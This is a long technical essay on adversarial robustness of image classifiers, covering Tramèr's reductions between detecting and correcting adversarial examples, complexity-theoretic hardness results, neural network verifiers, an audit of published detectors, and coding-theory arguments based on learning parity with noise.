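An adversarial example for the grey image is the same as a solution of the formula. For the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)", the image with values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7 makes a and c true and b false. This satisfies both clauses, so the network labels the image 1 and the attack succeeds. If a formula has no solution, every image gets the label 0.

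The proof works even with a small perturbation budget. An attacker who can move each value only slightly can still push it above or below the threshold, so a CIFAR-10-sized image can encode a formula with 3,072 variables. Marro and Lombardi also extend the result to ℓ2 and similar distances, to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, and to every kind of classifier that runs in polynomial time.

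The test in Theorem 5 is this attack problem, centred on the received image x̂ with a budget of ε/2. On the network above, the detector rejects the grey image if the formula has a solution and accepts it if not. Accepting an image amounts to proving that no adversarial example exists. Marro and Lombardi note that this problem is coNP-complete, where coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof.

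The search in Theorem 4 is for an accepted image near a rejected one. If we count ⊥ as one more label, this is the same problem of finding a nearby image with a different output. Renaming the label 0 as ⊥ in the construction above gives a detector that accepts only images that encode a solution, so this search is NP-complete too.

The reduction in Theorem 4 may not have to be this slow. Whenever the theorem's guarantee applies, an accepted image must exist nearby, so the classifier doesn't need to check whether one does. It also needs only the label, not the image itself.

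A variation on the construction shows that this does not help in the worst case. The detector now outputs A if an image encodes a solution in which the first variable is true, B if it encodes a solution in which the first variable is false, and ⊥ otherwise, including on the grey image. We run the classifier from Theorem 4 on the grey image, with ε/2 = 1/2 so that its search covers every image. If all solutions have the first variable true, the detector succeeds on each of them as a clean image, so the theorem guarantees the answer A. Likewise, it guarantees B if they all have the first variable false. If there are solutions of both kinds, either answer is fine. We then fix the first variable to match the answer and repeat with the second. After one round per variable, we have a complete assignment, which satisfies the formula if any assignment does. A polynomial-time method that met the guarantee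 of Theorem 4 for every network would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

### Training a robust network is harder still

Marro and Lombardi also considered the problem of making a network robust in the first place, on just one input x. The question is whether the network has a permitted setting of its parameters θ such that

for every x' within ε of x, f_θ(x') = f_θ(x)

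They proved that this problem is complete for a class called Σ₂P, meaning it is among the hardest problems in that class. Σ₂P contains questions of the form "is there a y such that, for every z, some quickly checkable condition holds?", where y and z have limited length. Equivalently, it contains the problems that would be in NP if we had a device that solved any NP problem in one step. Chess puzzles that ask for a move to which every reply loses have the same form. After proposing a move, the solver still has to check every reply, just as someone who proposes a θ still has to check every point in the ball.

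The proof splits a formula's variables between the parameters and the image. The network is robust on the grey image if the parameters make the formula false whatever values the image encodes. The proof permits only certain parameters because otherwise one could set every weight to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust but useless as a classifier, since it would give every image the same label.

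Most theorists expect Σ₂P to be strictly larger than NP. If so, even a machine that solved NP problems instantly could not train robust networks efficiently in the worst case. Tramèr's reductions avoid this harder problem because they start with an already trained model and require one NP-complete search per image. Marro and Lombardi see this as an opportunity for test-time defences in general, including their own Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming image to check whether its label is stable.

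### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

NP-hardness compares a problem's difficulty with that of other problems but does not give the number of steps needed to solve it. Until October 2026, theorists often used the exponential-time hypothesis to set a lower bound on that number. Combined with Marro and Lombardi's encoding, the hypothesis implied that the test in Theorem 5 needs at least 2^(cn) steps on some networks with n input values, for some constant c above zero. OpenAI's refutation of the hypothesis removes the support for this bound, as does the separate algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

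Many other lower bounds have lost their support in the same way. For example, researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that no algorithm could find a group of k mutual acquaintances in a large network much faster than brute force. A stronger version, which was also refuted, had supported bounds for problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms, such as finding two perpendicular vectors in a long list. These bounds are now unproven even conditionally, though, as Computational Complexity points out, they may still be true.

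The new algorithm does not speed up the search of the ball either. It applies to 3-SAT and versions with longer clauses, and other NP problems benefit only if they translate into 3-SAT without many extra variables. According to the blog, the travelling salesman problem gains nothing for this reason. The usual translation of a neural network into a formula also adds many variables, one for every logic gate in the network's arithmetic, so a network that performs millions of multiplications becomes a formula with many millions of variables. Trying every image in the 4/255 ball takes about 2^9738 runs of the network. An algorithm whose exponent is only slightly smaller than the number of variables in the network's formula would take far longer. Szeider's calculation also shows that the algorithm is itself an exhaustive search at any size a computer can hold. Lance Fortnow predicts in *Another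 Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the methods that practical 3-SAT programs already use.

NP-hardness is unaffected, because it depends only on polynomial-time translations between problems. A polynomial-time search that worked on all networks would still imply P = NP. Whether P = NP was an open question in early December 2026, when Fortnow advised readers in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) not to expect AI to settle it soon.

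### What exact verifiers can handle

These hardness results concern the worst case. Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs to encode formulas, regardless of how likely training is to produce them, and they say that proofs about typical cases are very difficult to obtain. They also list special cases with fast exact methods. For instance, Awasthi and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm that either proves a classifier based on quadratic polynomials is robust or produces an adversarial example.

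For trained networks, we have to rely on experiments. Marro and Lombardi used the exact solver MIPVerify to find the nearest adversarial example for about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset. The networks had about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of clean images correctly. The runs took about 45,000 core-hours, or roughly one core-hour for each pair of image and network. Even so, the solver failed to find the exact distance in 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. Finding the nearest adversarial example is more than Theorem 5 requires, since its detector only has to determine whether there is one within ε/2.

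Programs that answer this yes-or-no question are called verifiers, and they have improved a great deal. They compete every year at VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) lists thirteen tools.

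The winner, α,β-CROWN, first computes upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs that hold throughout the ball. If the bounds show that the true label always scores highest, the proof is complete. If they are too loose, the verifier picks a ReLU whose input could be positive or negative, treats the two possibilities as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each. It repeats this until it has settled every case or runs out of time. With k undecided ReLUs there could be as many as 2^k cases, so the method still takes exponential time in the worst case, but with good bounds a few splits are often enough.

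The table shows how well this works. The first two rows are competition results for the best tool on each task. The others come from a larger test in which Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network.

| Task | Network | Time limit per case | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 300 neurons, 5 inputs | 116 seconds | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, without the easiest cases | 19 or 21 layers | 100 seconds | 80% |
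| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | CNN-7 | 1,000 seconds | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 at 2/255 | wider CNN-7 | 1,000 seconds | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | CNN-7 | 1,000 seconds | 98.7% |

The results for the aircraft networks show progress, because some of the original proofs for them took days and others never finished. The CIFAR-10 figures need more careful interpretation because they come from CNN-7, a seven-layer network trained specifically to be easier to verify, which makes it less accurate. The version for 8/255 classifies only 57.2% of clean images correctly, against 93.6% for the best leaderboard model, and the verifier can prove robustness for 35.5%. The verifier probably settled such a high share of images at 8/255 because training had simplified the network so strongly. It ran out of time about five times as often on the more accurate version for 2/255.

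The CNN-7 network for 2/255 classifies 83.5% of clean images correctly and is provably robust on 66.0%. By Theorem 5, combining it with the verifier would give a working detector for attacks of up to 4/255, if the detector also rejected every image on which the verifier ran out of time. This detector would reject at least 17.5% of clean images and could take more than 15 minutes on a single image. Tramèr notes that a faster, approximate certificate can replace the exact test, but the detector may then reject even more clean images.

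A verifier could also run the search in Theorem 4 if the detector were a single network of a kind the verifier supports, but many detectors are not. For the detector by Xu and colleagues, for instance, someone would first have to express how it simplifies images in a form the verifier supports.

Verifiers also make mistakes. In the main part of the competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 3,164 correct answers from α,β-CROWN and one incorrect or unsupported answer, but the fourth-placed tool had 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. A detector that relied on a false proof of robustness could accept an adversarial example. To catch such bugs, the competition includes 100 networks, similar to those in Marro and Lombardi's proof, that encode random 3-SAT formulas with known answers and at most 100 variables.

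### Why codes can be fast to decode

Error-correcting codes have the same gap between checking and searching. Most codes in practical use are linear, which means a string is a codeword if it passes a fixed list of parity checks. Each check tests whether certain positions contain an even number of ones, so a receiver can detect errors by going through the list once.

Finding the nearest codeword, by contrast, is NP-hard for linear codes in general, because the maximum-cut problem, a standard NP-hard problem, can be reduced to it. The maximum-cut problem is to divide a set of points, some of which are joined by lines, into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. Each division can be written as a string with one bit per line, 1 if the line joins the two groups and 0 if it stays inside one. The strings from all possible divisions form a linear code. The string of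 all ones differs from a codeword in one position for every line that stays inside a group, so the codeword nearest to it gives the division with the most lines between the groups. This argument does not show that correction within the guaranteed distance is hard, because the string of all ones may lie further than that from the code.

Many codes have enough structure to make the search unnecessary. The version of the [7,4] Hamming code described earlier has three parity checks. Each covers its own check bit and three message bits, which are bits 1, 2 and 4 for the first check, 1, 3 and 4 for the second, and 2, 3 and 4 for the third. When noise turns 1011010 into 1001010, the first check passes and the other two fail. Only the third message bit belongs to exactly those two checks, so the receiver flips it. Each of the seven positions has its own pattern of failures, so the receiver can correct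 any single flipped bit without comparing the received string to others.

Reed–Solomon codes, which QR codes use, correct larger numbers of errors with algebra. The sender treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial P and transmits its values at n agreed points a₁, …, aₙ. The receiver gets values r₁, …, rₙ, of which up to e are wrong. Let E be a polynomial of degree e that is zero at the points with wrong values. Then

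P(aᵢ) E(aᵢ) = rᵢ E(aᵢ)

holds at every point, because either the received value is right or both sides are zero. If we write Q for the product PE, these are linear equations in the unknown coefficients of Q and E. The receiver solves them in polynomial time and divides Q by E to recover P. This works for any number of errors up to the half-distance limit.

The designers of these codes chose the codewords so that such equations would exist. A neural detector's accepted images depend on its training data and on many weights that nobody chose individually, and no comparable equation for them is known. Tramèr describes finding an accepted image as an intractable optimization problem when the detector is a deep network, and he considers an efficient reduction implausible, "at least with our minimum distance decoding approach". An efficient conversion that does not search the ball might still exist,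 although cryptographic constructions suggest that for some tasks it does not.

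## What the reductions say about published detectors

The classifier in Theorem 4 is far too slow to run, but the theorem helps check whether a detector's published results are plausible. Researchers have attacked robust classifiers for years and know roughly how accurate the best ones are. When Tramèr wrote, detectors had no comparable benchmark. Theorem 4 turns a claim about a detector at budget ε into a claim about a classifier at ε/2, which anyone can compare with the best known classifier at that budget.

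Tramèr illustrates this with two hypothetical defences for CIFAR-10: a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and a detector with 90% robust accuracy with detection at 8/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255, so specialists would have doubted the first claim immediately. The second was harder to judge, because the budget is larger but detection was supposed to be easier. However, Theorem 4 shows that the second claim implies the first, so anyone who doubts the first should doubt the second about equally.

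The comparison depends on the assumption that a slow search at test time does not by itself make a classifier much more robust, which Tramèr thinks likely but does not prove. It does not depend on whether robust classifiers exist, which most researchers already assume because people easily recognise slightly altered photographs. The theorem gives a specific classifier, built from an existing detector with no new training data.

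If a detector's claimed robust accuracy exceeds that of the best existing classifier at half the perturbation budget, the check does not establish whether the claim is wrong or the detector implies an unrecognized breakthrough in robust classification. Tramèr suspects errors, partly because many detectors only apply a standard statistical test to a network's internal values, and equally simple attempts at correction had failed. Passing the check means only that the claim does not imply such a breakthrough, and the detector's true robust accuracy may still be zero.

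### Turning published error rates into robust accuracy

Many papers on detectors do not report robust accuracy with detection. They often give a false-positive rate (FPR), which is the share of clean images that the detector rejects, and a false-negative rate (FNR), which is the share of adversarial examples that it accepts. Tramèr combines these with the classifier's error rate on clean images:

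robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (FPR + FNR + clean error)

Each rate measures one way the defence can fail on an image, and the share of images with at least one failure is at most the sum of the rates.

The formula is conservative because it counts some images more than once. If the classifier mistakes a clean dog for a cat and the detector also rejects the image, that image adds to both the clean error and the false-positive rate. If the three rates are 20%, 19% and 5%, the formula gives a lower bound of 56%, but the true figure is 80% when the two smaller groups of failures lie entirely within the largest. The check uses 56%, which makes it easier for the detector to pass.

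The formula takes the false-negative rate from each paper unchanged, so it is not conservative about that rate. Most of the papers measured it on a few fixed attacks. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. It reports tests of an older detector by Lee and colleagues, which measures how far a network's internal values lie from those typical of each class. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 92.6% of adversarial examples from Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, at a budget of 8/255, but only 49.3% at 4/255. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can stop at 4/255, so the false-negative rate at the larger budget is at least 50.7%, not the 7.4% measured at 8/255 alone.

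Tramèr had to leave out detectors whose papers report only an AUC score. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial example as more suspicious than a random clean image. It summarises performance over all thresholds, so it does not give the error rates at any one of them.

### The audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the check to 14 detectors published between 2017 and 2021, and 12 failed. Two of the 14 had results on two datasets, which makes 16 comparisons. Eight of these are on CIFAR-10, for detectors by Yin et al., Feinman et al., Miller et al., Raghuram et al., Roth et al., Lee et al., Li et al., and Ma and Liu. The classifiers in the last column are by Rebuffi et al.

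| Detector | Distance | Budget ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier's robust accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin | ℓ2 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | ℓ2 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | ℓ2 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | ℓ2 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | ℓ∞ | 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth | ℓ∞ | 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
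| Lee | ℓ∞ | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li | ℓ∞ | 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Miller and colleagues claimed 75% robust accuracy for their detector at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. Theorem 4 would convert it into a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier achieved 30%. None of the detector papers in the audit mentions that its method would imply such an advance.

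Raghuram and colleagues' results are more instructive because they used adaptive attacks. At a budget of 4.0, their detector rejected at most 20% of clean images and missed at most 19% of attacks, and the classifier had a clean error of 5%. These are the rates in the example above, so their results imply a classifier with at least 56% robust accuracy at a budget of 2.0. The best classifier at that budget reached 10%. Tramèr concludes that their attack was probably much weaker than the strongest possible one, and that a better attack would break the detector.

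On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues reported even better results at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, where the detector missed at most 5% of attacks and rejected at most 20% of clean images. But 8.9 is much more than the average distance between an MNIST image and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker who starts with a 4 can usually replace it with a genuine picture of a 9. No detector can handle both the attacked 4 and the clean 9 correctly, because they are the same picture and it must either accept or reject it. Tramèr notes that such an attack would trivially reduce this detector's accuracy to chance, yet the formula gives it a robust accuracy with detection of at least 74%. The comparison classifier's robust accuracy at half the budget is 0%, but the check was hardly needed because the full budget is too large for the task to make sense.

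The two detectors that passed were by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The latter claimed 30% on ImageNet at 2/255, compared with 55% for a classifier at 1/255. The proven figures for published certified detectors are also close to what the reductions predict.

Tramèr describes the classifiers implied by the 12 failures as far more robust than the best known, but this is too strong for three of them. Feinman's claim exceeds the comparison figure by seven points, Grosse and colleagues' by four on MNIST (98% against 94%), and Yu and colleagues' by two on ImageNet (7% against 5%). A slightly better classifier could close these gaps. The other nine claims exceed their comparison figures by at least 11 points, and several by more than 40.

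The comparison figures have weaknesses too. They come from attacks, which give upper bounds on the classifiers' true robust accuracy, so the real gaps are larger. However, some of the ℓ2 budgets are several times the leaderboard's 0.5, and a classifier trained for a budget of 2.0 might do better than 10%, though it would have to reach 56% for Raghuram's claim to be unremarkable.

### How detectors fare under adaptive attacks

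Some of these failures were already known. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner broke ten detectors, including designs by Grosse, by Feinman, and by Hendrycks and Gimpel that later failed Tramèr's check. Hendrycks and Gimpel had claimed 76% on ImageNet at 10/255, compared with 30% for a classifier at half that perturbation budget.

Carlini and Wagner set a high bar for calling a detector broken. They assumed that its owner would tolerate rejecting half of all clean images, and required that it still miss half of the attacks, which is no better than tossing a coin. They tested three kinds of attacker:

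- Attackers who did not know that there was a detector, but used a strong attack on the classifier, made six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than their designers had believed.
- Attackers who knew everything about the detector broke all ten.
- Attackers who knew the method but not the detector's trained parameters also broke all ten, using adversarial examples that they had made against a substitute model.

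They also measured how much larger a perturbation had to be to get past each detector than to fool the unprotected network. Five of the ten detectors required no increase on either MNIST or CIFAR-10. The most effective design, by Feinman and colleagues, runs the network several times, each time with a random part switched off, and checks whether the answers agree. It raised the necessary perturbation by 85% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. The adversarial CIFAR-10 images were still indistinguishable from the originals, because the perturbations that fool an unprotected CIFAR-10 network are so small.

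Recent papers more often include adaptive attacks, and some of their results are much more modest. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) introduces a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of 20.7% to 23.4% against an attacker with full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector, depending on how much weight the attack gave to deceiving the detector. A result like this would easily pass the check at any of the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

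*Learning to Verify* (November 2026) makes a fairer comparison by testing a new detector and several older ones, each with an attack aimed at that detector's own score. The new detector does best on all three datasets, but at a false-positive rate of 5% it catches only some of the successful attacks, and the share varies by dataset. Both papers use a false-positive rate at least five times what Carlini and Wagner think a practical system could tolerate. A stricter threshold would reject fewer clean images and let more attacks through.

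### The check with the records of 2026

The comparison figures in the audit are from 2021 or earlier, and classifiers have improved. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network now ranked first on RobustBench was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images and has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. The most robust model in Bunzel's survey, with 75.28% under AutoAttack, has dropped to second place because an attack better suited to its design reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%. The highest figure comes from a vision transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and learns how they relate. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song et al., 2025) reports 74.97% under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it reports 86.06%.

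To check a detector at 8/255, we need the record robust accuracy at 4/255, but the leaderboard has no track for that budget. A classifier's robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, so the vision transformer's robust accuracy at 4/255 must be between 74.97% and 95.76%.

Older measurements allow a rough estimate within that range. RobustBench lists the largest 2021 networks by Rebuffi and colleagues, trained without external data, at about 88.5% accuracy on clean images and 64.5% at 8/255, a drop of 24 points. If Tramèr's 79% at 4/255 is for one of these networks, about 40% of that drop occurs by 4/255. *SDM* (2026), a paper on attack methods, reports a less favourable case. The attack success rate against one defended network rises from 33.2% at 4/255 to 58.8% at 8/255, so about 56% of the loss occurs by 4/255. The current leaders lose 20 to 21 points between clean images and 8/255.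 Applying the two proportions to them gives a robust accuracy of roughly 82% to 88% at 4/255.

The invented detector with 90% at 8/255 would therefore still fail, but perhaps by only a few points instead of 11. The check becomes more lenient as classifiers improve, so whether a detector fails depends on the year someone runs the check.

Seven of the eight CIFAR-10 claims in the table failed originally, and four of them still fail without any need for estimates:

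- Lee's detector implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255, and Li's implies one with 80% at 13/255. Such classifiers would do at least as well at 8/255, where the best figure is 74.97%.
- Yin's implies 90% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.85, which is more than the vision transformer achieves at 0.5.
- Ma and Liu's implies 96% at 2/255. None of the robust networks on the leaderboard reaches 96% even on clean images, and neither does the vision transformer.

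The claims by Feinman, Miller and Raghuram are harder to update because current benchmarks do not cover ℓ2 budgets between 1.35 and 2.0. On the defended network in *SDM*, the strongest attack succeeded 93.1% of the time at 1.5 and 98.9% at 2.0. This is a single network and not a record, but these success rates leave far less robust accuracy than the 75% and 56% that the detectors of Miller and Raghuram imply at about these budgets.

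### A detector that depends on a secret

The October 2026 detector by Kaul and colleagues is a more difficult case, because it keeps part of its design secret from the attacker. It works roughly as follows:

1. Multiply each colour value by a power of ten and drop the decimals. With a factor of 100, the value 0.38 becomes 38.
2. Replace the result with one of the two neighbouring prime numbers, here 37 or 41, and scale back to 0.37 or 0.41. A secret bit for each colour value determines whether to round down or up.
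3. Find the reference images closest to the input, once by comparing the network's internal features and once by comparing the rounded images. Measure how much the two neighbourhoods differ in their geometry and labels.
4. Pass these measurements to a small trained classifier, which decides whether to reject the input.

The idea is that an adversarial perturbation moves an image far towards the wrong class in the network's feature space, but does not move it in the same way among the rounded images. For a clean image, the neighbourhoods in feature space and among the rounded images should differ more predictably.

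Kaul and colleagues report enough figures to apply the formula for fixed attacks. On CIFAR-10, their detector caught 96.6% of adversarial examples made by AutoAttack at 8/255, and the whole system handled 94.1% of a test set correctly, half of it clean and half adversarial. The system therefore accepted and correctly labelled 91.6% of the clean images. Since it failed on 8.4% of clean images and 3.4% of adversarial ones, its robust accuracy with detection is at least 88.2%.

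If this held for every possible perturbation, Theorem 4 would turn the detector into a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255. That would be good reason for suspicion, because 88% is at the top of the range estimated for the best classifiers, and the detector uses a ResNet-18, which is much smaller than the networks that lead the leaderboard.

However, the theorem does not apply directly to a claim about attackers who lack the secret, because the search may return a wrongly labelled point that an attacker could find only by knowing the secret bits. It does not apply to the signature-based detector of Garg and colleagues for much the same reason.

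A weaker version of the check still applies if the detector's only protection is a random secret that the attacker does not know. Running the detector with every possible secret and taking a vote gives a new detector that has no secret. The new detector outputs a label if more than half of the secrets lead to that label, and otherwise rejects the image. It fails on a clean image only if an attacker who does not know the secret could succeed on that image with a probability of at least one half. The share of such images is at most twice the attacker's average success rate, where success includes the detector's failures on clean images. The voting detector is extremely slow, but so is the search in Theorem 4, and the theorem still applies to it.

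Removing the secret may therefore double the error. For the detector by Kaul and colleagues, the error rises from 11.8% to at most 23.6%, so the implied classifier has a robust accuracy of at least 76.4% at 4/255. Classifiers had already reached 79% by 2021, so the reduction gives no reason to doubt the claim.

Experiments support the view that the detector's robustness comes mostly from its secret. Kaul and colleagues first tested attackers who knew the whole design except the secret bits, and the detection rate stayed between 84% and 90% on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 they then revealed the secret in stages. The detection rate fell from 86.7% when the attacker knew none of the bits to 76.2% with half of them, 65.3% with three quarters and 55.2% with all of them, which they describe as near chance.

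The comparison with chance suggests that these rates are overall accuracies on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, where guessing would score 50%. In the AutoAttack test, the detector rejected only about 1% of clean images. If it did the same here, an accuracy of 55.2% means it detected only about 11% of the attacks once the attacker knew the secret. Most balls would then contain points that evade the detector, so its true robust accuracy with detection would be far below the 88% measured with fixed attacks.

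The paper's title describes detection as provable, but its theorems do not guarantee it in every case. Under certain assumptions, the main theorem guarantees that the mismatch between the two neighbourhoods differs between clean and adversarial images by at least some margin. This margin is the largest of two calculated values and zero, so the theorem gives no protection when both values are negative.

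The detector's security therefore depends on how hard it is to work out the secret bits, or to find a perturbation that succeeds without them. Carlini and Wagner could attack a detector without its trained parameters by training a substitute on similar data. Random bits are better protected against this approach because training data contains no information about them. An attacker might still learn something about the bits from which images the detector accepts, and Theorem 4 does not limit how much.

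## The view that limited computation separates detecting from correcting

The slow step in Tramèr's Theorem 4 is a search for an accepted input, which is NP-hard in the worst case. This does not rule out a conversion from detection to correction that is fast for most detectors, or one that avoids the search. The best argument against such a conversion comes from error-correcting codes. For some codes, a perfect detector is simple to build, but nobody knows a fast way to correct errors, and cryptographers rely on that difficulty.

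### A task built from a random linear code

For example, suppose a code encodes messages of k = 500 bits as codewords of n = 1,000 bits. The code uses 500 random strings of 1,000 bits, one for each message bit. The codeword for a message is the sum of the strings whose message bit is 1, where sums are bit by bit and 1 + 1 = 0. The clean inputs are random codewords, the label is the first message bit, and the attacker may flip up to ε bits.

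Codewords of such a code are almost always far apart. The difference between two codewords is itself a codeword, and each nonzero codeword is a random 1,000-bit string. A random string has at most 109 ones with probability about 2^−507.5. There are 2^500 codewords, so the chance that some pair differs in fewer than 110 positions is about 0.5%.

The detector computes the code's 500 parity checks and rejects the input if any fails. If they all pass, it solves linear equations for the first message bit. An attacker who flips between 1 and 109 bits cannot reach another codeword, so the detector rejects every perturbed input and labels every clean one correctly. Its robust risk with detection is therefore zero at ε = 109, and the checks take about half a million bit operations. The detector is also easy to learn, because Gaussian elimination (the standard method for solving linear equations) recovers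 the code and the labelling rule from 510 labelled codewords with more than 99.9% probability.

Theorem 4 turns this detector into a classifier that corrects up to 54 flips, but its search covers about 10^90 strings. A faster method picks 500 positions at random, computes the message from them, and checks whether the resulting codeword is within 54 flips of the input. This can succeed only if the attacker flipped none of those positions, which is true of about one choice in 10^17. A very large computing effort might manage 10^17 guesses, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Doubling k and n roughly squares the number of guesses, while the detector's work only quadruples.

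### Learning parity with noise

Correcting random flips in a random linear code is known as learning parity with noise (LPN). Let M be the matrix whose rows are the 500 random strings, s the message, and e a string with a 1 wherever the attacker flipped a bit. The perturbed input is sM + e. Each of its bits gives the parity of a known selection of the bits in s, but about 5.4% of these parities are wrong. Gaussian elimination would find s quickly if there were no errors, but because it combines equations, the wrong ones make its results useless. The LPN assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm that knows M can even tell sM + e from a random string.

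A classifier for this task needs only the first bit of s, but finding that bit is hard too. Let a be the first row of M. The input is either r or r + a, depending on the first bit of s, where r is a noisy codeword for the other 499 bits. Under the LPN assumption, r looks random to any fast algorithm. Adding a fixed string to a random string gives another random string, so the input looks the same whichever label is correct, and a fast classifier can do little better than guess.

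Suppose a general, efficient version of Theorem 4 could turn any fast detector at ε into a fast classifier at ε/2. Given M, one could then compute the parity checks, build the detector, apply the conversion and label noisy codewords, which would break LPN. The argument holds even if the conversion has full access to the detector's program, so it goes further than the earlier point about methods that use only a model's outputs. It follows from standard facts about codes but does not appear in Tramèr's paper.

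The argument also applies to conversions that lose more than a factor of two. Theorists believe LPN is hard at any constant noise rate, so a general conversion from ε to ε/100 would also break it once the codes were long enough. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) notes that the problem becomes easy only when the noise rate falls below about log k/k. It also lists the best known algorithms. One takes time 2^O(k/log k) and needs about as many noisy parities, and another takes time 2^O(k/log log k) with polynomially many. Both are faster than exhaustive search but far slower than polynomial time.

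The hardness of LPN is still only an assumption, and results against other hardness assumptions appeared in 2026. The exponential-time hypothesis (ETH) was refuted in October, and Cook (2026) described a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) concerns learning with errors (LWE), a relative of LPN that uses whole numbers up to some limit q instead of bits. It gives an algorithm that takes time 2^Θ(n/ln ln n) for certain ranges of q and of the noise. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Anthropic found an attack on lattice-based encryption, which relies on problems related to LWE, and one researcher described it as a surprise. These results concern lattices or logical formulas, while LPN is a problem about binary codes.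 Even a subexponential algorithm for LPN would not close the gap between detection and correction, which would take a polynomial-time algorithm.

### The nearest published result

LPN rules out a fast general conversion, but a fast classifier might still exist for each particular code, because someone with unlimited time could study the code and find short advice, called a trapdoor, that makes decoding fast. Degwekar and colleagues therefore use a stronger assumption, LPN with preprocessing, under which no such advice helps when the noise rate is constant.

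Their task differs slightly from the one above. The codewords are eight times as long as the messages. The first class consists of codewords, and the second consists of codewords with every bit flipped. The attacker flips a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. If the assumption holds, a noisy codeword looks like a random string. Flipping every bit of a random string gives another random string, so noisy inputs from the second class look random too. No fast classifier can therefore tell the two classes apart, even one built with unlimited time and full knowledge of the code.

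Degwekar and colleagues consider only classifiers that always give a label, but a parity-check detector also works in their setting. It accepts codewords and fully flipped codewords and rejects every other string. In a typical code of this kind, the closest accepted strings differ in about 29% of their bits, so the detector withstands any smaller number of flips. A classifier with unlimited computation can correct about half as many. The formal theorem lets the attacker flip a quarter of the bits, which is too many for any classifier to correct. Their overview uses 10%, which a classifier with unlimited computation can correct but a fast one cannot. A fast detector still works at 10%, since that is well below its 29% limit.

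They also construct a task for which a fast robust classifier exists but no fast learner can find one. The trick is to hide a set of unusually sparse parity checks in the code:

1. The code has n hidden checks on strings of 8n bits. Each check covers an odd number of bits, at most √n/3, and no bit belongs to more than √n/3 of them.
2. A codeword passes every hidden check. A codeword with every bit flipped fails every one, because an odd number of flips changes a parity.
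3. An attacker who flips √n bits changes the result of at most √n × √n/3 = n/3 checks.
4. The classifier counts the failures. It finds at most a third for the first class and at least two thirds for the second.

A learner can recover the code from examples, but under the LPN assumption no efficient algorithm can distinguish the code's parity checks from random ones or find the sparse checks among their combinations. As a result, no efficiently learned classifier does better than chance, even when the adversary can flip only about √n/3 bits. A detector that uses the ordinary checks is still easy to learn, and it works even when a constant fraction of the bits are flipped.

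### A gap in the opposite direction

Correction can also be fast where detection is slow, which would rule out a general efficient version of Theorem 5. One example uses a pseudorandom generator G, a fast function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no fast algorithm can tell from a random string. Such generators exist if LPN is hard. Suppose G turns 128 bits into 256, and each input is a list of 301 blocks. The attacker's budget is the number of blocks it may replace.

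- In class A, the first 201 blocks all contain G(s) for a random seed s, and the last 100 all contain s.
- In class B, the first 201 blocks all contain the same random 256-bit string, and the last 100 are blank.

The classifier corrects an input by taking the most common string among the first 201 blocks and applying G to each of the last 100. If any result matches that string, it answers A, and otherwise it answers B. An attacker who replaces 99 blocks cannot change which string is most common, and leaves at least one copy of the seed in a class A input. In class B, the string almost certainly has no seed. The classifier is therefore fast and robust at a budget of 99.

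Theorem 5 then guarantees a slow detector against 198 replacements, but no fast detector works even against 100. With 100 replacements, the attacker can blank out every copy of the seed in a class A input. This leaves only the copies of G(s), which a fast algorithm can't distinguish from a clean class B input. A good detector must answer B on the clean input but not on the attacked one, so it would have to distinguish G's output from random strings. The slow detector can do this by trying all 2^128 seeds.

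If LPN is hard, neither of Tramèr's conversions has an efficient version that works for every task. This result depends on Tramèr's definitions of robust risk, and Gluch and Goldwasser obtain an efficient equivalence under different definitions.

### Tasks that are hard for detectors as well

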